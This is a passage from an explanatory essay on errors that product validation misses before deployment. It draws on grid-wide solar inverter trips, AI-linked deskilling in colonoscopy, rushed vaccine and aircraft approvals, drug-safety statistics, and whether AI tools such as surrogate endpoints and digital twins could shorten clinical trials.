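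A solar inverter that disconnects from the grid for five minutes does little harm by itself. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on power lines in southern California. The worst, at 11:45 a.m., lasted about 42 milliseconds before protective equipment cleared it normally. It did not cut off any solar plant from the grid, yet the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. The inverters came from ten manufacturers and served 26 solar developments, according to Bauer, in *Blue Cut Fire and Canyon 2 Fire Disturbance Analyses*.

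NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the loss mainly to two settings. Inverters supplying about 700 megawatts shut down because they measured the grid's frequency as below 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, but the short circuit had distorted the voltage wave from which the inverters calculated it. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading, which left no time for the distortion to pass. Inverters supplying about 450 megawatts more stopped briefly because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and they took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying another 100 megawatts or so tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet explained.

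The inverters had the certificate that the electrical code required, but this added to the problem because the tests followed a standard for small generators on local lines. Those generators should disconnect quickly so that they don't keep a cut-off section of the grid live, whereas large solar plants on the main grid need to stay connected through a brief disturbance. Some manufacturers had also misread a table in NERC's rules as requiring inverters to disconnect at 57 hertz, when it only permitted them to. The inverters worked as designed, but the design was wrong for the grid, just as the one per cent rule was wrong for the electricity meter.

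After the fire, manufacturers played recordings of the short circuit into inverters in the laboratory, and one model again measured a false low frequency. A bench test of a single inverter could therefore have revealed the error years earlier, if someone had thought to use that waveform. Tests on a clean supply would not have revealed it, even if ten thousand inverters had been tested separately. A bench test also could not have shown how much the error mattered, because that depended on how many inverters shared the settings and how much of California's power they supplied. In NERC's simulations, one fault on a transmission line could lower the voltage enough to interrupt up to 7,200 megawatts.

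Once engineers knew what to look for, they found that the problem kept recurring. California's grid operator and the local utility counted eleven such events from August 2016 to May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. After a routine fault in Texas in 2021, solar plants up to 200 miles away lost more than 1,100 megawatts of output (NERC, 2021). NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four more events in 2024, the largest of which removed 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power.

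NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* lists ten large disturbances since 2016 with a combined loss of nearly 15,000 megawatts, about two thirds of it between 2020 and 2024. Losses grew partly because there were more inverters, but planning studies did not predict these major events, according to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025). *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, attributes part of the problem to a lack of adequate specifications for how an inverter should behave as part of the whole grid. A simulation could in principle reveal harmful interactions between inverters and the grid before anyone installs the equipment, but only if its model inverters behave like the real ones.

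By the time the interaction became visible, the inverters were already installed across the grid. The settings on some inverters are easy to correct. After the fire, the manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on a low reading. Keeping inverters running when the voltage drops is harder. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business.

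### Changes in users

A product can also change the people who work with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could check how well doctors did without it. They compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, leaving out a familiarisation period.

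Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to relying on AI may become less attentive without it.

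The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, however, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged but could not account for the heavier workload or unrecorded differences. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be partly chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

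The study is therefore decent evidence that detection fell but weak evidence that AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to settle whether it did. A larger study would give a more precise estimate, but it could not show the effect much sooner, because each doctor must first work with the AI long enough for their performance to change. If the effect is real, it appeared within about three months, but we don't know whether it would grow, level off or disappear over several years.

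If working with AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, a trial that compares examinations with and without AI will exaggerate what the AI adds. An ordinary trial could therefore miss the decline and even mistake it for a benefit. After the AI was introduced, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it switched on and 22.4% without it, which looks like an improvement. But the 25.3% is lower than the 28.4% they found before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance.

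### What a longer trial would still miss

A longer trial before approval catches a delayed effect only if the trial lasts longer than the delay. De Havilland's fatigue test covered almost twice the Comet's planned life, but the specimen was unrepresentative. Five years of measuring extra heartbeats would not have shown whether patients were dying, and a trial that never tests doctors without the AI cannot show whether their own skills have declined. Interactions are the hardest errors to find before deployment, because a pilot project with a few inverters cannot reproduce a grid that relies on thousands of them.

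| Kind of error | Elapsed time? | Exposure? | Real deployment? | Would more test units show it sooner? | Do long trials before approval also miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed effects | Yes | Yes, if the harm is rare | No | Not before the delay has passed | If the delay outlasts the trial |
| Accumulated damage | Yes, unless engineers can speed up the cause | Yes, on each unit | No | Only by revealing how much units vary | If the specimen or the loads are unrepresentative |
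| Misleading surrogates | Often little | Yes, with a count of the real outcome | No | Yes, if the trial counts that outcome | If they rely on the surrogate |
| Interaction among many units | Little | Many units connected at once | Yes, or an accurate simulation | Only if they share one system | Usually |
| Changes in users | Yes, probably months | Yes, across many users | Yes, or a trial in ordinary working conditions | Not before users have had time to change | Unless they also test users without the product |

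## What happened when validation was shortened in the past?

Long trials miss some errors, and shorter ones presumably miss more. The difference depends on what a company or regulator leaves out to save time. COVID-19 vaccines went from design to public use in eleven months and proved about as safe as their trials had suggested, apart from a few rare harms. A polio vaccine paralysed children within days of its release in 1955, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a certification that had taken almost five years.

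### COVID-19 vaccines

A new vaccine has traditionally taken ten years or more to develop. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. On 14 December, Americans outside the trials began receiving a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

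The US government's vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, helped companies carry out development steps in parallel instead of one after another, as they normally would. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how companies combined or overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human trials. Some also relied on data from earlier vaccines built on the same technology.

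Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government put more than $18 billion into development and advance purchases, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money and factories would have thrown away the doses, but no patient would have been worse off. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that this reorganisation mattered more than any scientific discovery. That may understate the role of the science, since *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* notes that earlier research on related viruses had already shown which protein to target.

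Recruitment was also much faster than usual. Pfizer's main trial began in late July and had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September, Roll Call reported, whereas a typical drug trial takes more than 16 months to enrol its participants. Organisers of the US trials built on existing research networks and tested different vaccines under harmonised protocols, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*.

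High infection rates then shortened the wait for results, because a vaccine trial can't measure protection until enough participants have caught the disease. By mid-November, Pfizer's trial had recorded 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, which implies an efficacy of 95%. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial might have taken years. Early in the pandemic, some people worried that trials would stall because of too few infections. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recounts that others proposed replacing the final phase with a trial that deliberately infected volunteers, to save months and thousands of lives.

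Every company in the program still tested its vaccine for safety and antibody response in a small group before starting a large trial. The FDA also refused to consider a vaccine without large-trial data on "well over 3,000 vaccine recipients", according to FDAnews.

However, the FDA accepted less follow-up than usual. To license a vaccine, it generally wants at least six months of safety data. For emergency authorization, it asked that at least half of the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained that harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks. They conceded that some of the new vaccines used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used, which was an argument for waiting longer. But waiting longer would also have delayed vaccination during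 a pandemic that, by January 2021, was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

The two-month rule had critics on both sides. The FDA published it amid reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The rule made authorization before the November election very unlikely. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative on the FDA's advisory committee, asked whether two months wasn't "a little short", RAPS reported, since the World Health Organization recommended three.

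Several rare harms appeared once millions of people had been vaccinated:

| Harm | Vaccine | Approximate frequency | Public use began | Regulators responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergic reaction | Pfizer, Moderna | A few per million doses | 8 December 2020 (UK) | 9 December 2020 |
| Blood clots with low platelets | AstraZeneca | 1 in 100,000 people | 4 January 2021 (UK) | Suspensions in March, EU warning on 7 April 2021 |
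| Blood clots with low platelets | Johnson & Johnson | 1 in 300,000 people | Early March 2021 (US) | US pause on 13 April 2021 |
| Inflammation of the heart | Pfizer, Moderna | 1 in 10,000 boys aged 16–17 after the second dose, much rarer in most others | 14 December 2020 (US) | US warning on 25 June 2021 |

These harms were rare, and most cases began within days or weeks of a dose, as Krause and Gruber had expected. Following the same volunteers for six months would therefore have barely improved the chance of detecting them. A trial with 20,000 vaccinated people has only an 18% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000. It would need about 300,000 vaccinated people for a 95% chance.

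Even when a case occurred during a trial, investigators could not tell whether the vaccine had caused it. In the autumn of 2020, a young man in Johnson & Johnson's trial developed a clot of this kind. The company paused the trial, investigated and found no clear link to the vaccine. In April 2021, US regulators paused the vaccine's use after six cases in about 6.8 million doses.

Heart inflammation took longer to recognise, partly because the young men most at risk were among the last to be eligible. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to 1,131 children aged 12 to 15 and found no cases. By the rule of three, that result could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 380. About 150 million Americans were fully vaccinated by the time of the US warning.

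Releasing the vaccine early did make it much harder to use the trials to look for late harms. Krause and Gruber wanted companies to keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible, but within months the companies had offered the vaccine to most people in those groups.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. More than 400,000 children had received the vaccine in the trial. There was good evidence that Salk's design worked, but much less evidence that five companies could make it safely in large quantities.

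Manufacturers made Salk's polio vaccine by growing large amounts of dangerous virus and treating it with formaldehyde until, in theory, none survived. For the trial, companies had to produce 11 consecutive batches without live virus, and outside laboratories retested the vaccine. By the time it licensed the vaccine, the government had dropped the requirement for consecutive batches and relied mainly on the companies' own tests. A company could throw away a batch that failed and sell the next one without reporting the failure.

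Cutter Laboratories, a small family firm in California, threw away batches that contained live virus. It also sold batches that had passed the mandatory safety tests but still contained live virus, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Clumps of cell debris had probably shielded the virus from the formaldehyde, and the tests sampled too little vaccine to find it reliably. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists several causes, including that the manufacturers did not fully understand how the killing process worked. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after she injected them with samples of Cutter's vaccine, but her superiors did not act on this warning.

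About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine in ten days, and about 120,000 doses were contaminated. Children who caught the virus passed it on to relatives and neighbours. In total, the vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Other accounts put the number of people disabled at about 200, probably because they include milder paralysis.

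Officials found the problem quickly because paralysis began 4 to 10 days after vaccination. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after it was licensed, but by then nearly everyone who would receive it already had. A staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the harm. There was about one severe case for every 2,400 people who received Cutter's vaccine, so vaccinating a first group of 10,000 children could have been expected to lead to about four cases, if their doses came from typical batches. Waiting two or three weeks before vaccinating more children would have been long enough to see those cases.

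The government had a good reason to hurry. Polio epidemics peaked in summer, and the disease had made nearly 58,000 Americans ill in 1952. But a three-week delay in April would have caused few deaths compared with a delay lasting all summer.

*Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* traces modern vaccine manufacturing rules to the Cutter incident. Companies must now validate their production process at roughly the scale they will use for the public. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* warns that this step can delay approval when trials go quickly.

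The precaution also mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021, a factory in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses, with an ingredient from AstraZeneca's vaccine. Quality checks caught the mistake. The FDA had not yet authorized the factory, so none of those doses reached patients.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received its certificate in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

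Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main rival. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines the pressure this competition created. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics, and it considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator.

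Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. But the MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft feel like earlier 737s to pilots (Fortune, 2020).

In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

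At first, MCAS was meant for rare, high-speed turns. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

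Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had treated that delay as typical, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor. By assuming a quick response, Boeing put the failure in a milder category, which required less evidence.

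Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption that pilots could handle an unintended MCAS activation, but its engineers triggered MCAS without simulating a faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the test pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and conflicting warnings that both crews had to deal with at the same time as MCAS.

This was mainly a failure of validation. The software read its sensor and moved the tail as its detailed specification required, but the specification was based on a false assumption about pilots. The House committee notes that Boeing's own higher-level requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with the piloting of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive, and in both crashes it did interfere. A thorough check against those requirements might have caught the fault, so verification was also incomplete.

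The crashes also exposed weaknesses in delegated review. In a survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they felt "undue pressure". In 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. An international team of aviation experts concluded in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that delegation could be safe if the FAA supervised it adequately, but found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's evidence. The process for certifying changes to an existing aircraft had been followed, but it didn't require Boeing to analyse how each change might interact with the rest of the aircraft and its crew.

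After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar fault, and Boeing began revising the software. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States. In its summary of the redesign, the FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the tail as separate safety issues.

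### Do faster drug approvals lead to more safety problems?

Famous disasters may be unrepresentative, so researchers have also studied large groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. During that time, 71 of them (32%) were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or were the subject of an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years, according to HealthDay. This delay is unsurprising because most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist.

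Drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on a surrogate endpoint, had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). Drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times the rate, and one would expect a higher rate if faster review itself caused more safety events.

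A more recent study also has mixed results. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, found that 130 of 560 drugs (23.2%) approved from 2001 to 2019 had a safety action. For 260 of the more recent drugs, they compared how soon the first action came:

| Type of drug or review | Time to first safety action, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
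|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough designation | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |
| Fast-track designation | 0.22 | 0.08–0.64 |
| Review longer than 400 days | 0.16 | 0.03–0.73 |
| Drug for a rare disease | 8.29 | 2.43–28.27 |

A ratio of 0.10 means the first safety action tended to come in a tenth of the time. Safety actions therefore came sooner for drugs on two of the fast routes, but also for drugs with unusually slow reviews.

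These studies can't show that speed caused harm, mainly because the FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to review quickly. Its fast routes are for drugs that treat serious diseases, and those drugs may be both more powerful and more dangerous. Reviews may also go faster when the evidence is clear and slower when FDA staff have doubts from the start.

Safety actions are also an imperfect measure of harm. A drug for a rare disease has few users, so its harms are hard to detect, and a late warning doesn't mean the drug is safe. A warning may also mean that post-market surveillance is working. Joseph Ross, an author of both studies, told MDedge that the warnings showed the FDA was following new drugs well, but that persistently faster evaluation could still compromise safety. Doernberg and colleagues say their study was not designed to establish causes, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug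 Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

Other studies differ on which expedited programs carry more risk. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group that opposes the FDA's plan for one- to two-month reviews, cites a study in which drugs in expedited programs had a 38% higher rate of safety changes to their labels. Another study found more safety changes after accelerated approval but not after other expedited programs, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs*. In that study, drugs with fewer patients in their pre-approval safety data did not generally have more safety events later.

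Evidence about deadlines comes closer to isolating the effect of haste. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA decisions cluster just before the legal deadlines, and that drugs approved in that period later have more safety problems. Reviewers who are short of time might approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned further. But difficult applications also take longer to review and so are more likely to reach the deadline, which means the evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that haste caused the problems.

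### The cost of waiting

Patients can also die because a useful drug reaches them late. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

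Philipson and colleagues derived the gain in years of life from a dollar estimate, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They estimated that the law was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to consumers and drug companies, then converted that sum at $100,000 per year of life. Between a third and a half of the total is company profit. Their estimate of harm covers only withdrawn drugs, and withdrawals were 3 of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted.

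Public Citizen is much more critical of the same law. In a study reported by FDAnews, drugs the FDA approved before the law had a 21.2% chance of a boxed warning or safety withdrawal, compared with 26.7% for those approved afterwards. Public Citizen acknowledged that this doesn't prove the law was responsible. The law's benefits probably outweighed its harms, because much of the time saved came from hiring more reviewers to shorten the queue, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

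Estimates for single drugs can go wrong in other ways. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But after several years of use, British doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Related drugs that don't cause this damage do prevent deaths after heart attacks, so American patients probably did miss some benefit while waiting for one.

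### Idle time or evidence?

The COVID-19 vaccine program saved most of its time by removing gaps between steps and paying for factories early. It risked money so that it could still collect most of the evidence. By contrast, the officials who licensed Salk's vaccine dropped a check on whether manufacturers could make it consistently, and Boeing never tested how ordinary crews would respond to a realistic sensor failure.

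In both bad cases, the missing evidence would have taken little time to gather. A few weeks of staged rollout would probably have revealed the live virus, and a few days in a simulator could have cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about pilots. Boeing had nearly five years to run that test, but competition discouraged it from looking for results that would make the aircraft more expensive to sell.

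Approving a product on little evidence doesn't always end badly. In August 2020, Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine after testing it on only 76 people. A later large trial put its efficacy at about 92%, although other scientists questioned the data. The decision was still reckless, because a trial of 76 people could not rule out a serious harm affecting one person in 30.

Idle time between trials can be useful. While a company plans its next trial, harms have time to appear in volunteers from the last one. If researchers had started a larger trial of the hepatitis drug fialuridine straight after the first ones, they would have exposed many more people before its delayed harms appeared. Companies can overlap trials fairly safely when there is good reason to expect harms to appear quickly, as the FDA expected with vaccines. With a new kind of drug, they may not know how long to wait, and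 the gap between trials may be the only follow-up that the first volunteers get.

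## Can AI shorten validation without missing these errors?

AI could shorten validation by inventing products whose benefits are easier to prove, or by giving researchers faster ways to prove them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) mainly on better products. He thinks developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish.

### Drugs that barely work

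Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so a company needs a huge trial to measure both. A drug with a strong effect can be shown to work sooner and wins approval more easily. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example, but thinks even they could arguably have been approved in about two months.

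He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, assuming a year per drug, many drugs in development at once and "a few tries" at each problem. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. Experiments take time, he writes, and researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn things they can't work out by logic.

He still held this view in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". He worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them. He thought regulators might not need all of today's procedures for drugs whose safety and benefits are "really crisp and clear".

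Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a drug's chance of success and the duration of its trial are separate variables. If nine in ten drugs succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce nine times as many medicines, but each trial could take as long as before. (Teslo attributes the one-year figure in the interview to Amodei. Patel said it, but it matches Amodei's essay.)

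Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes very similar bone loss, so companies can tell early which drugs are promising. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because even people with weak bones don't break them often. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

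Teslo expects investors to favour diseases where proof comes quickly. She cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half of those for solid tumours.

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how long trials take, because it allows for several tries. Three one-year tries fit into five years, but three four-year tries take twelve.

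### Would a stronger drug need a shorter trial?

Osteoporosis doesn't fully answer Amodei, since he is talking about the size of a drug's effect. A drug can be very likely to work and still work only moderately well. The statistics support him on this point. For an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a trial with half its patients on placebo needs about 31.4 / (ln *R*)² fractures, where *R* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. If 0.5% of untreated women break a hip each year, the trial needs:

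| Share of hip fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 631 | 140,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 17,400 |
| 80% | 12 | 4,000 |

The formula is rough for numbers as small as 12, but the trend is clear. A trial of 4,000 women could probably prove the benefit of an excellent drug in a year.

But a stronger benefit doesn't make harms easier to detect. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib in a trial of 16,071 women that began in 2007. The drug roughly halved fractures of the hip and spine, and in 2012 the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping early because the drug was clearly working. Merck kept following many of the women. After a median of nearly four years, 187 women on the drug had had a stroke, compared with 137 on placebo, an increase of 37% (95% confidence interval 10% to 71%). That is about one extra stroke for every 160 women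 treated, and Merck abandoned the drug in 2016.

If fractures and strokes had both occurred at a steady rate throughout the main trial, the first six months would have produced about 89 spinal fractures on placebo and 41 on the drug, which is very strong evidence of a benefit. They would also have produced about 17 strokes on placebo and 22 on the drug, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial needs about 317 strokes for an 80% chance of detecting a 37% increase. Merck would have needed about 60,000 women to record that many in one year.

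For a deadly disease, this hardly matters. Patients would accept one extra stroke in 160 for a drug that cured pancreatic cancer, and regulators could reasonably approve it after a short trial. Amodei's argument is much weaker for drugs that fairly healthy people take for years, including the anti-ageing drugs he hopes for. Even a large benefit can also take years to appear. A pill that prevented every case of dementia would show no benefit in a trial of 50-year-olds until people on placebo began to develop the disease.

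### What the tools can replace

Researchers also have tools that might speed up the testing itself. These tools differ in which parts of testing they remove and which errors that appear late they could still miss.

| Tool | What it mainly removes | Late errors it could help find | Late errors it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trial administration | Paperwork | None directly | The same ones as an ordinary trial |
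| Better surrogate endpoints | Exposure and some waiting | Drugs that fail to help, if the surrogate is sound | Harms that the surrogate doesn't measure |
| Simulation and digital twins | Exposure, and waiting if the model is accurate | Interactions and accumulated damage from known causes | Anything the model leaves out |
| Formal proof of software | Exposure in software tests | Faults that need rare inputs or long running times | Errors in the specification |
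| Denser monitoring | The delay before someone notices a problem | Delayed effects with early signs; changes in users | Harms without early signs |

Automating administration is the safest of these, because patients still take the drug for just as long. Perrigo (2026), in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials*, reports that Formation Bio claims to save up to half of a trial's time by using AI for tasks such as recruitment and regulatory filings. The company doesn't try to shorten the treatment period.

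The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development modelled the use of an AI agent from the company Medable in one cancer drug program and found a more modest saving of about ten weeks, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). That is roughly 2% of the ten years a typical drug takes to develop, and staff would presumably spend some of the saved time checking the agent's work.

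Results can also be worse outside the study that first reported them. In one study, AI that matches patients to suitable trials reduced screening time by 43%, but ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI for early-phase clinical trials* reports that the AI's matches were less accurate than hoped in a 2026 real-world test.

Even perfect automation would not shorten the time patients spend on treatment and follow-up, which is about 39 months for a typical drug. To reach Amodei's one year, companies would also have to observe patients for much less time.

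### Bone density instead of broken bones

A surrogate endpoint can shorten that observation. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis. Companies can now use it in Phase 3 trials instead of counting fractures, which took two to five years.

The evidence came from 52 finished trials, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. Drugs that raised bone density more also tended to prevent more fractures. On at least one measure of density, the gain explained more than 65% of the variation in how well the drugs worked, and 65% is a common benchmark for a strong surrogate.

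The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites estimates that trials will now need only 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. Eighteen months looks too short, since the FDA's measure requires 24 months of follow-up for each patient. The new surrogate could therefore cut the number of patients in a trial by more than 90%, but it would reduce the trial's length by much less.

The loss of exposure matters for drugs like odanacatib, which also raised bone density. In a two-year trial with 500 women on the drug and 500 on placebo, about six women on the drug and four on placebo would have had a stroke, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down bone. *Beyond resorption-driven coupling*, a review, explains that the enzyme also helps to remodel artery walls, and a bone scan can't show what happens there. The FDA could ask for a larger safety trial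 as well, but the company would then lose much of the saving.

The surrogate can also fail to predict the benefit, as the suppression of extra heartbeats did in CAST. In an earlier trial, fluoride made bones denser but did not reduce fractures, because it changed the mineral and left the bone brittle. The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone, and regulators now expect animal evidence that a drug makes bones stronger before human trials begin. That is more reassuring for familiar kinds of drugs than for one that works in a new way.

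Getting bone density accepted took twelve years, although doctors had measured it since the 1980s. A small group of academics started the project in 2013 with about $2 million in total. They spent years finding old trial data and negotiating with the companies that held them, then seven more going through the FDA's process. More staff would have sped this up, and AI could presumably do much of the searching, paperwork and analysis. But AI would still have needed the data from those 52 trials, in which patients spent years taking the drugs and sometimes broke bones.

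### The simulator needs slow data too

A digital twin is a model's forecast of how a particular patient would fare without the new drug. Researchers train the model on patients from earlier trials, then compare each new patient's actual results with the forecast. If the correlation between the forecasts and the results is *r*, the number of patients the trial needs falls by a fraction of about *r*², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter. Needing fewer patients doesn't shorten the time they have to take the drug.

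Because the twin describes a patient who never took the drug, it can't reveal the drug's unknown side effects. The smaller trial is also less likely to find them. If a side effect never appears in a trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk a third higher when a quarter fewer patients take the drug.

Unlearn, a company that makes digital twins, says its models can also help design the next trial before the current one ends. That would shorten the gap between phases, but the gap sometimes gives slow harms time to appear.

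A more ambitious model would simulate what the drug does to the body, and could in principle replace both exposure and waiting. So far, computers predict a molecule's basic properties much better than its effect on a disease. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, compared with the usual half, but about 40% passed Phase 2, which is the usual rate. IQVIA's 2026 figures show the same pattern. Simulations of the power grid have also performed poorly on complex systems. NERC reported in 2025 that planning studies had not predicted the major losses of solar power.

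These simulations may improve, but someone has to check the improvement. Testing a simulator that predicts outcomes ten years ahead requires ten-year results, which exist only for products that people began using at least ten years ago. The simulator will therefore be most reliable for designs that resemble older ones. Simulation would be most valuable for really new designs, because engineers and doctors have no experience with them, but there are few or no relevant results to check those predictions against.

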